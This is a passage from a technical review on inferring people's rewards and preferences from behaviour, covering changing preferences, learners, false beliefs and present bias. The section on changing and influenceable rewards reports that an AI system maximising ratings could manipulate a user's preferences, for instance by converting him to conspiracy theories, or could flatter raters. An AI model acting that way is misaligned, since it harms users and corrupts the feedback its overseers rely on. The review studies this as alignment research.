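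In the same experiment, SWIRL's history-dependent rewards lowered the held-out score. Ke and colleagues suggest that merging repeated behaviours caused this by making the time between recorded steps uneven. They also take the lower score as a sign that the mice's behaviour had no long-term dependence on the past. If uneven time steps caused the drop, the lower score isn't evidence that such dependence was absent.

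### Which goal should an assistant serve?

Recovering the hidden goal and adding it to the recorded state solves the problem of predicting what a person will do, but leaves open which of the person's goals an assistant should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget this and order fast food. Knowing what she wanted each time, and whether she has changed her mind or is giving in to temptation, doesn't settle what the assistant should do.

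"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" uses a dynamic-reward Markov decision process to model a person whose goals can change. The person has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge events, and a reward function R_θ that depends on it. The assistant's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. If no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which θ to judge policies by.

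The choice matters because an assistant can make a person easier to satisfy. In another example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Over H steps, a system that always shows them collects −100 + 100(H − 1), which is positive when H is at least 3, so a system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, when a person's preferences can change once and permanently, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change if it raises the achievable long-run average reward.

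Always using the original preferences doesn't prevent this either. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him in it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a problem with each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
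| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or make the person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often permits almost nothing |
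| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Less capable, and still favours tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of the person, who must all do at least as well as without the AI | Often permits only inaction |

They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble the first objective, because these systems count clicks as they happen. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the second. A chatbot could raise its score by persuading or flattering the rater.

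*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers having an assistant aim for the preferences people would have when fully informed. This could work if their preferences change only because they learn more about what they want. It doesn't help when informed preferences also change, through drift or deliberate choice, or when someone has adapted to oppressive or addictive circumstances. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* extends the concern about AI influence on preferences to groups. An AI system that serves many people might have an incentive to make their preferences more alike, because uniform preferences are easier to satisfy.

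Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will work for all such cases. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whether to serve a friend's earlier or later goals.

Developers mostly design personal assistants to follow the user's latest preference. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an explicit memory of a user's preferences and revises outdated ones, such as a favourite drink, after feedback. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether language models can track such changes over long histories. It uses generated users because a real conversation can fit several sequences of preferences, which leaves no certain right answer. A model scores a point when it ranks the response that fits the user's current preference above four that fit other values of that preference.

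This rule is surely right for a favourite drink. The histories in *HorizonBench* are also fixed in advance, so a model can't raise its score by changing the user. But if the assistant applied the same rule to Alice, it would order the fast food she once asked it to refuse.

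## Inferring rewards from a person who is still learning

A person's behavior can change during a session even when their goal doesn't, because they are learning how to achieve it. Suppose someone tries two unfamiliar options equally often for 20 trials, then chooses the better one 95% of the time for 20 more. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the later choices imply a difference in reward of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Over all 40 trials, the person chooses the better option 72.5% of the time, so a fit that assumes their behavior is stationary gives a difference of only log(0.725/0.275) = 0.97.

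The Boltzmann model's probabilities depend only on β times the difference in reward, so the model can explain the early choices in two ways. An analyst who fixes β at 1 infers a weak preference, while one who fixes the difference at 2.94 infers a β of 0.33, which describes a careless person with a strong preference. Neither explanation describes someone who chose evenly because they didn't yet know which option was better.

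More data slowly reduce the influence of the early trials. The fitted odds are 10 to 1 with 200 trials after the exploration and 16 to 1 with 1,000, compared with true odds of 19 to 1. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that this kind of averaging eventually works if the person follows the Boltzmann model and their estimates of the rewards approach the true values fast enough. The early mistakes shift the observed choice frequencies by at most β/2 times the person's average estimation error so far. In the example, this bound is 0.37 after 40 trials, and the actual shift is 0.225. The bound on the error in the inferred reward is much looser because it is also divided by the probability of the least likely action, which is 0.05 here.

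### Preferences that only a learner reveals

Giles and Chan model the learning and use the early trials as evidence, whereas averaging treats them as contamination. Their simulated learner keeps an estimate of each action's value in each state, starting at zero, and applies the Boltzmann model to these estimates. After each run, it moves the estimates towards what it experienced. The observer replays this process for every candidate reward, filling in the rewards the learner would have received and calculating how probable the next run would be. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to combine the probabilities from all the runs.

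In their simplest example, action A usually produces an apple and action B usually produces a banana, but with probability ε the outcome is the other fruit. The observer sees the fruit and wants to infer which one the demonstrator prefers. Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, β is 2, and a learner values an action at whatever their first try of it yielded. If the first try is A and produces an apple, an apple lover repeats A with probability 88% and a banana lover with probability 12%. These figures do not depend on ε, because the learner reacts to the fruit they got.

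An expert who already knows ε responds to the average outcome instead. An apple-loving expert picks A 98% of the time when ε is 0, 69% when it is 0.4 and 50% when it is 0.5. At 0.5 the action does not affect the outcome, so the expert's choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A learner who has not yet discovered this still returns to the action that produced the fruit they like.

Giles and Chan then built a four-state environment with four candidate rewards that all lead to the same stationary Boltzmann policy. A stationary demonstrator can never reveal which reward is correct, so the probability of the true reward stays at 25%. When the demonstrator was still learning and β = 5, this probability approached 100% over 500 runs.

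The learner's starting estimates help to explain this. Adding 5 to every action's value in a state doesn't change an expert's choice, because the expert compares the actions with one another. But a learner who has tried only one action compares its value, including the extra 5, with a starting estimate of zero for the others, so the addition can change what the learner chooses. The extra information therefore depends on the observer knowing the starting estimates, and a real person may begin with different expectations.

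A more natural test used a slippery five-by-five grid with a hole and two reward squares. Each reward could be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, giving 25 possible reward pairs, each with a prior probability of 4%. The learner could reveal more about the rewards than the stationary demonstrator when β was 2, but the stationary demonstrator revealed more when β was 10.

An observer that wrongly treated the learner as stationary gave the true reward a probability of just over 4% after 181 runs. The opposite mistake, treating a stationary demonstrator as a learner, was about as harmful. As the learner converged, its runs fitted the stationary assumption better, but Bayesian updating keeps the misleading evidence from the early runs.

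Getting the details of the learning process wrong was usually less harmful than ignoring learning. Giles and Chan varied λ, which controls how the learner assigns credit. At 0, the learner judges an action by its immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state, and at 1 by everything that follows in the run. When the true λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for every assumed value from 0 to 0.8. A wrong λ was about as bad as ignoring learning only when the true and assumed values were near opposite extremes. This is encouraging, but all these learners belong to one family, and the observer always knew β. The test doesn't cover a person who learns from instructions or has a sudden insight.

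In randomly generated environments with three to six states, a single run from a learner revealed less about the reward than a single run from a stationary demonstrator. Taken together, though, the learner's runs revealed more than the stationary demonstrator's, usually within the first 30 runs. A stationary demonstrator keeps showing roughly the best way to act, while a learner also shows how they judge the worse outcomes they meet while learning.

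### Using improvement as evidence

Giles and Chan's exact calculation is practical only for a short list of candidate rewards. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, avoid the list by assuming that each of the learner's policies improves on the last in a specific way, called soft policy improvement:

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(Q₁(s, a) / α).

Here Q₁(s, a) is the long-term value of taking action a and then following the old policy π₁, including a bonus for randomness, and α sets the size of that bonus. Taking logarithms recovers Q₁ up to a constant in each state. Removing the value of what happens next then gives a reward:

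r(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + αγ E[KL(π₁(· | s′) ‖ π₂(· | s′))].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the last term measures how much the learner changed its behaviour in the next state, s′. Jacq and colleagues prove that this reward has the same optimal policy as the true reward. If the learner's behaviour does not change, the divergence is zero and adds no information, leaving only α log π, the reward that fits any averaged policy.

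An observer normally has recordings instead of exact policies, so the practical method has four steps:

1. Clone a separate policy from the recordings of each stage of learning.
2. Estimate the divergence between each policy and the next.
3. Start with a reward equal to the log-probabilities of the last cloned policy.
4. Adjust this reward until it explains all the improvements together, with a separate correction at each stage for the part that doesn't affect the optimal policy.

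Jacq and colleagues tested this on a small grid, where the best possible score was 5.68. They always assumed that the learner used soft policy improvement, although only the learner in the top row did.

| How the learner improved | Learner's best observed score | Score after training on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
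| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Jacq and colleagues also tested the method on four simulated robots, scaling the scores so that the learner's first observed score was 0 and its last was 1. Training on the inferred reward gave scores of 1.40 to 1.54 on three of them, but −0.99 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Hopper often fell early in training, and they suspect this led the method to assign reward to lying on the ground. The scores above 1 exceed the learners' last observed performance but not necessarily their best, because the observation ended before they had reached it.

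If a learner choosing between two options goes from picking the better one 50% of the time to 95%, the model gives the correct reward difference of 2.94 with α = 1. But the model also implies that the learner should finish learning in one improvement. If the rate rises from 50% to 70% and then to 95%, the two improvements imply reward differences of 0.85 and 2.94, and no single reward fits both.

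Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, add that people make mistakes while learning, so their performance can fall as well as rise. Their method, LOGEL, assumes that the learner adjusts the policy parameters θ in the direction that raises expected reward fastest:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ Gₜ ω.

The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance travelled and effort, and ω contains the weights. The matrix Gₜ describes how a small change in each policy parameter would change the expected total of each feature, and αₜ is now the size of the learner's step. The observer clones a policy from each stage to estimate θₜ, estimates Gₜ from the same recordings, and chooses ω to minimise

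Σₜ ‖(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) − αₜ Gₜ ω‖².

This is an ordinary least-squares regression of policy changes on reward gradients. If the step sizes are unknown, the observer alternates between estimating them and estimating ω.

With two options, θ can be the log-odds of choosing the better one. At even odds, the gradient is 0.25 times the difference in reward. A rise of 0.5 in the log-odds implies a reward difference of 2 if the step size is 1, but a difference of 1 if the step size is 2. When the step sizes are unknown, a fast learner with weak preferences looks the same as a slow learner with strong ones, so the method can recover only the relative weights.

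LOGEL recovered these weights on a grid from four kinds of learner, including some that did not follow gradients. Jacq and colleagues' method failed with one of the four and needed more stages of learning with two others. LOGEL also found a useful reward for Hopper. The Hopper comparison favours LOGEL because its designers gave it suitable features, such as the distance the robot had moved, while the other method had to learn a reward with a neural network.

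### Estimating a policy that keeps moving

Both methods need a good estimate of the policy at each stage. For the robot tasks, Jacq and colleagues used 2,048 state-action pairs per stage. These came from a program that kept its policy fixed while collecting them, but a person's policy may change a little after every attempt.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, pool consecutive runs into bundles and clone one policy per bundle. A neural network then learns a reward that would explain the change in parameters from one bundle to the next, so no one has to choose features. Larger bundles contain more data but mix more stages of learning. If the policy changes by at most ε between runs, the squared error in the cloned policy is, with high probability, at most

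4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4 log(|Π|/δ) / (BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²,

where B is the number of runs in a bundle, T the length of a run, |Π| the number of possible policies and δ a small probability that controls the confidence level. The middle term shrinks as bundles grow, and the others increase.

The method was tested on a seven-by-seven grid with 5,000 runs of 15 steps, in bundles of 15. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 57.8 on average, and the learner's own policy scored 57.5. The first 750 runs were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. The error bound can't explain this success. The largest possible error is 1, and with the experiment's γ of 0.999, the bound's first term is below 1 only if ε is less than about 0.00002. The method also assumes that the observer knows the learner's step size, which is unknown when the learner is a person.

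*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tracks a reward while the demonstrator is still learning. It reconstructs gradients from the learner's successive parameter values, which the observer has to see directly. This could work when the learner is a computer program, but a person's parameters are not visible.

A less demanding approach uses only the order of the recordings. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) applies a method called T-REX to runs from a learning program and assumes that later runs are better. As *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) explains, T-REX fits a reward by giving run j a probability of

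exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

of being better than run i, where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are their total inferred rewards. On simulated robots, ranking by time gave results comparable to true rankings at most stages of learning. With people, anything that changes steadily during a session could mislead the method. If operators grow tired and move more slowly, for example, it could infer that they like moving slowly.

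### What the length of exploration reveals

A person who is still learning takes longer to rule out an option that is nearly as good as the best one. An observer who cannot see the person's rewards may therefore still learn something about them from when the person stops trying an option. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) uses this to estimate rewards in bandit tasks.

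One of the learners they consider tries all remaining options in turn and drops an option when its average reward falls 2√(2 log T / t) below the best average, where T is the total number of trials and t is the number of tries of each remaining option so far. An observer who knows this rule can use the same expression to estimate how much worse the dropped option is. If T is 1,000, the estimate is 0.74 for an option dropped after 100 tries and 0.37 for one dropped after 400. An observer who knows the form of the rule but not its constants can still infer ratios, for example that one option is twice as far below the best as another.

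Guo and colleagues also prove that, for any learner and any method of inference, the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the learner tries the inferior option. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many tries, and a learner who gives up quickly on bad options is harder to learn from. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) similarly found that people who do better at such a task alone are not always easier for a robot to help, because the robot benefits when their choices communicate the rewards they have seen.

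A learner's exploration reveals nothing about rewards if the learner would explore the same way whatever they found. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner who chooses at random for a fixed number of trials and then commits to the option with the best average reward. The learner's choices show which option had the best average, but not how much better it was than the others.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general negative result. If the observer knows only that the learner's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best but isn't guaranteed to learn anything else. Someone who picks the same option every time might strongly prefer it or be indifferent between all of them. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' positive result, which relies on the observer knowing the rule that makes the learner keep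 testing the alternatives.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, aim to recover the learner's current reward estimates, which may be wrong. In their model, the probability of choosing an option depends on its estimated reward divided by the learner's uncertainty about that estimate. This uncertainty depends on how often the learner has tried each option, so an observer who knows how noisy the rewards are and how uncertain the learner was at the start can calculate it without seeing any rewards.

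Suppose a learner in one version of the model chooses the better of two options 70% of the time. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, as after three tries of each option in Petriconi and colleagues' basic set-up, the learner believes the options differ by 0.52. If the standard deviation is 0.1, as after 99 tries of each, the learner believes they differ by 0.10. An observer using the Boltzmann model with a fixed β would infer the same difference in both cases.

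Once the learner almost always picks one option, very different beliefs produce nearly the same behaviour, so Petriconi and colleagues use only trials on which the learner is still exploring. They also need accurate choice probabilities, which they estimated in one test from batches of 500 to 2,000 choices during which the learner did not update its beliefs. It would be hard to stop a person from learning over that many choices.

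### Novices with a robot arm

The experiments above used simulated learners. People who are new to a robot make errors with more structure than these models allow. *Demonstration Sidetracks* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings of 40 passers-by in a university building who used a game controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar and pour its contents over ice cream. Each person had up to three minutes to practise and then gave one demonstration, and 33 of the 40 succeeded.

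Robotics experts labelled three kinds of inefficient behaviour: exploring the controls, making mistakes, and moving back and forth to line up the arm. A script marked a fourth, pauses of at least a second. Together, the four took up about 48% of the recorded time. The lining-up movements were concentrated where precision mattered, with 73% starting and ending within ten centimetres of a jar or the cup. A model with independent random errors would spread these movements over the whole task, and a reward fitted to them might include a preference for hovering near jars.

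The evidence on timing is weaker. Fang and colleagues report that 52% of explorations and 59% of mistakes happened within four seconds of a change between sub-tasks. But each demonstration had six such changes and lasted only 84 seconds on average. If the four-second windows extended both before and after each change, they could cover up to 57% of the time, and the reported percentages would be close to chance.

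Each person gave only one demonstration, so the study can't show how people improve. Some of the patterns might also persist with practice. People controlled only one direction in 75% of the time steps when the arm was moving, which Fang and colleagues attribute partly to the controller. An improvement-based method would need several recordings from the same person, in the order they were made, to separate habits like this from behaviour that fades with experience.

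### Discarding practice trials

Researchers commonly let demonstrators practise before collecting data. Giles and Chan think their results justify this, since the earliest runs misled the stationary observer most. In the example with two options, dropping the right number of trials removes the bias completely but leaves fewer choices of the inferior option.

| Trials discarded | Expected share for the better option | Difference inferred from that share | Chance that the other option never appears in the rest |
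|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 0.97 | Almost zero |
| First 10 | 80% | 1.39 | Almost zero |
| First 20 | 95% | 2.94 | 36% |
| First 30 | 95% | 2.94 | 60% |

If the other option never appears in the remaining data, the best-fitting difference in reward is infinite, and the analyst has to rely on a prior. Discarding too much data can therefore make the preference impossible to measure, although discarding too little makes it look weak.

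Recordings of practice also include situations that experts avoid. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous positions and shows how they react. Recordings of the same driver after training might contain no such positions. In Sivakumar and colleagues' grid, the inferred rewards were likewise least certain for the squares the learner rarely visited.

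What an observer can learn from practice trials depends on why the person behaved as they did and whether the observer can see the outcomes. If the person explored for exactly 20 trials because the instructions told them to, and the observer can't see the outcomes, those trials contain no information about the strength of the person's preference. If the person stopped exploring when they felt sure, the number of trials is informative. If the observer can see the outcomes, each reaction to a good or bad result is also evidence. But early errors may only show that the person is getting used to a joystick, in which case a model should not treat them as experiments with different rewards.

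People may still be learning after a fixed practice period. Fang and colleagues' participants practised for three minutes, enough for about two attempts at the average pace, and the inefficient behaviour still made up nearly half of the demonstrations that followed. It is safer to record the practice as well, including its order and outcomes, and leave it out only when fitting a stationary model. The analyst can then check whether behaviour was still changing after the cut-off, and fit a learning model to the early trials if a plausible one exists.

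## Inferring rewards from false beliefs and abandoned plans

A learner's mistakes fade with experience, but people also act on settled beliefs that are wrong. In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A method that assumes the person knew the café was closed has to attribute the trip to another motive, such as a liking for walks.

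Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the person wants the café or a walk. Someone who wants a walk goes this way with probability 0.3. Someone who wants the café goes with probability 0.9 if they think it is open and 0.05 if they know it is closed. An observer who assumes full knowledge calculates

P(café | trip) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.3) = 14%.

The equal priors cancel. If the observer instead allows an 80% chance that the person doesn't know, the trip has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73 under "café", and

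P(café | trip) = 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.3) = 71%.

The trip is also evidence about what the person knew. The probability that they were unaware of the closure rises from 80% to 93%.

Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who takes an ineffective drug. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. In another of their examples, someone who keeps forgetting their passwords might appear to enjoy resetting them. Such forgetting is hard to capture even in a model that allows for uncertain beliefs, because people forget some strings of characters and not others.

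### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, treat the person as someone who acts on a belief about the world and revises it as they look around. The observer considers many combinations of starting belief and reward, and does three things for each:

1. Update the belief. If y is a possible state of the world and oₜ is what the person can see from position xₜ, the new belief is bₜ(y) ∝ P(oₜ | xₜ, y) bₜ₋₁(y).
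2. Plan from that belief. The person follows the Boltzmann model, but Q(b, x, a) is now the action's value given what the person believes, including the value of finding out more.
3. Invert the model. Multiply the probabilities of all the observed actions by the prior probability of the combination, then compare the results.

The updating step matters once the person takes more than one action. Suppose the person finds that the café has closed for good, but makes the same trip the next day. Someone who wanted the café would be unlikely to go back, so the probability that the person wanted it falls from 71% to 29%. An observer who assumed the person's belief had not changed would instead raise it to 88%.

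Baker and colleagues tested the model on animations of a hungry student walking around a campus. The campus has two parking spots for three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), and a building hides one of the spots. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The best explanation is that the student wanted the Mexican truck, which never appears.

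Sixteen people watched the animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find behind the building. The table shows how well their average ratings correlated with the full model and with two simpler ones.

| Model of the student | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Has beliefs and updates them | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
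| Has beliefs but never updates them | 0.61 | 0.39 |

These correlations cover 54 of the 78 animations, because many participants found it confusing to give ratings halfway along a path. Beliefs were harder to infer than desires, which Baker and colleagues attribute to movements often directly revealing a goal but rarely a belief. The experiment is good evidence that people reason about others in roughly this way, but not that their conclusions are correct, because the animated student had no real desires to check them against.

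### Giving in to temptation

People also abandon plans without learning anything new. One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership, with k = 1. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

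Standard reward inference uses exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ for each step of delay. This is the only kind of discounting that never produces such reversals. A standard method would therefore have to treat the unused membership as a mistake, or conclude that the person likes being a member.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build the reversals into the model of the person. The value of action a in state s, seen from d steps away, is

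EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where U is the immediate reward and a′ is the action the person expects to take next. A naive planner predicts a′ with the delay set to d + 1, as if their future self would weigh rewards as they do today. A sophisticated planner sets the delay to 0, which is how the future self will really choose. The naive planner joins the gym and never goes, while the sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't join.

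The test case is a small street grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. The shortest route to the café passes a doughnut shop. Alice, a naive planner, sets out for the café but gives in when she gets close to the doughnuts. Beth, a sophisticated planner with similar preferences, takes a longer route to avoid passing the doughnut shop.

Given a person's route, the method computes a joint probability for their rewards, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type of planning. From Alice's route, it infers that she either acts very randomly or is a naive planner. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

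In one example, the same person eats doughnuts in two episodes and goes to the café in another, taking Beth's detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, even though they chose it less often. This is only a slight leaning, but the probability rises if the prior makes very random behaviour less likely. Without hyperbolic discounting, the model infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the detour as noise.

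"Prefers" here means that the café gives more reward in total when delay doesn't count. Eating doughnuts is therefore a lapse by definition in this model. Another observer might say that the person switches between two stable goals, and we couldn't tell which description is right from the three routes alone.

### What human judges concluded

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's route. They had seen two earlier episodes that suggested the walker preferred the café, and they knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

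The second experiment removed this background information. The judges, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's, wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences were now more common than temptation. One judge suggested that the walker hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop. Others thought Beth had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, because even a walker who discounts hyperbolically is likely to take Alice's or Beth's route only for a narrow range of rewards.

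In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and 54% inferred a preference for the café, close to the model's 59%. With 50 yes-or-no answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 68%, so the result is compatible with an even split. Evans and colleagues describe it as a majority and give a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, but that is about one standard error. The result still suggests that people don't simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

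Evans and colleagues acknowledge the need for a better standard than human judgement. As in the food-truck example, nobody could check the inferred preferences by asking Alice what she wanted.

### A task left until the last day

Steinhardt and Evans apply the same idea to procrastination. In this example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of −1 and later a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the ninth.

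A hyperbolic discounter can do this even if she cares about the task. Suppose k = 1, R = 2.5 and the reward arrives the day after she works. Ignoring the tiny penalty for delay, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. She therefore puts it off, and makes the same calculation every day until the last. On the last day she would get nothing by waiting, so she works.

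Steinhardt and Evans ran two inference methods on her choices. One assumed that she was rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After she had waited for six days, this method assigned a very high probability to R being less than the cost of the work, meaning that she didn't care about the task. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned to where it had started, because it now attributed her whole record to noise. The other method allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

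Their example fixes the cost of working at 1 every day. If the cost varies, a rational person has reason to wait. Suppose the task costs 1 on a busy day and 0.2 on a free day, and one day in ten is free. Someone who cares a lot about the task and has no bias would wait for a free day. In 43% of cases (0.9⁸), none of the first eight days is free, and this person is still waiting on the ninth.

Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that this ambiguity is general. They use a common simplification of hyperbolic discounting that multiplies all future payoffs by a present-bias factor, which is below 1 for a biased person and 1 for an unbiased one. They assume that the person's net benefit from finishing varies randomly from day to day, unseen by the analyst. If the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any degree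 of present bias, some distribution of net benefits fits the data, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

Assuming a particular distribution of payoffs gives a definite answer, but it can be wrong. Heidhues and Strack simulated someone with no present bias (a factor of 1) whose payoffs followed a uniform distribution. An analyst who assumed other common distributions, with the correct mean and variance, estimated a present-bias factor between 0.56 and 0.82, which would be a substantial bias. Some of these wrong models fitted so closely that an analyst with limited data would struggle to notice the error.

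Asking each day what the person would pay to keep the option of waiting helps separate the two explanations. That amount falls quickly as the deadline approaches if the person is waiting for a better day, and more slowly if the person is present-biased. In Heidhues and Strack's example, five days of answers were of no real use, but twenty days gave a precise estimate if the analyst already knew that the person had no other kind of discounting.

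### Mistaken ideas about the controls

A person can know where everything is and still be wrong about what their actions will do. Someone who underestimates gravity in a landing game will keep crashing, and a method that assumes they understand the physics may infer that they don't mind crashing. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead assume that such a person acts almost optimally according to their own model of the physics.

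Their method starts with demonstrations of tasks whose rewards are known. It fits the person's internal model, T(s′ | s, a), to make their actions likely under the same exponential choice rule as entropy-regularised reward inference. It then uses T instead of the real physics to infer what the person wants in a new task.

Even when the rewards are known, one task is not enough to infer what a person believes about the effects of their actions. If the person is supposed to reach a target, a belief that every action leads straight to it can explain anything they do. Reddy and colleagues rule out such explanations by using several tasks, or by assuming that the person's internal model resembles the real physics.

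In a simulated grid, a standard method failed to learn useful rewards from a person with a wrong internal model, but it succeeded when it used the internal model that Reddy and colleagues had inferred. A method that estimated the internal model and the rewards at the same time did better than a random policy but much worse than their method.

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible flag positions was a separate task. The best-fitting internal model had a slower game speed than the real game. To assist the players, a program used this model to predict where they expected the craft to go when they fired a thruster, then chose the real action that would bring it closest to that point.

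| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "I didn't crash" (1 to 7) | 1.17 | 3.00 |

Players also made successful landings significantly more often with assistance. Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence that the internal model was accurate, since nobody can measure a player's real beliefs. But a player who understands gravity perfectly but reacts too late might look like someone who expects a slower game. Assistance lowered the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help such a player too. The study didn't infer rewards from people, because everyone's goal was to land between the flags.

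### Limited foresight and later work

Some plans fail because the person didn't think far enough ahead. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed 18 people a maze in which gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. In one animation, the character wants the red gem but uses a key on the first of two doors without collecting the other keys it needs, which puts the gem out of reach. The participants recognised the goal as soon as the door opened. Inference with the Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and favoured a yellow one that needed no keys, because a good planner who wanted the red gem wouldn't have wasted the key.

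Alanqary and colleagues' model assumes that people plan a few steps at a time and sometimes slip when carrying out a plan. Across 16 animations, its inferences correlated with the judges' at 0.87. It did slightly worse than simpler models when the character made only slips, so its advantage over them came from allowing for short-sighted plans.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to real behaviour in simulated traffic. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a road and, from an earlier study by other researchers, of 47 people overtaking cars on a motorway. Their method learns one reward and several policies that plan different lengths of time ahead, such as 2.4 to 4.8 seconds in the driving task. Another network sets the weight of each policy in each situation. On episodes not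 used for training, the method correctly predicted 64.7% of actions for crossing and 71.8% for driving, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method.

These gains don't prove that people's foresight varies in this way, because a mixture of policies is more flexible than a single policy and the network that sets the weights learns directly from the recorded human actions. Participants' own reports, which are separate from the recordings, are more persuasive evidence. Measures of inferred foresight correlated with reported anxiety in the crossing task and with reported impulsive movement in the driving task.

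Other recent work focuses on beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) still infers goals and beliefs together, using the same three steps as Baker and colleagues. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to infer changing beliefs from what people see and do, since records of their true beliefs are rarely available. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for social behaviour, estimates each individual's beliefs from the recordings and then infers rewards as if those estimates were correct. This simplifies the calculation, but any error in the estimated beliefs carries over into the rewards. The paper leaves joint inference of beliefs and rewards to future work.

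### The growing influence of the prior

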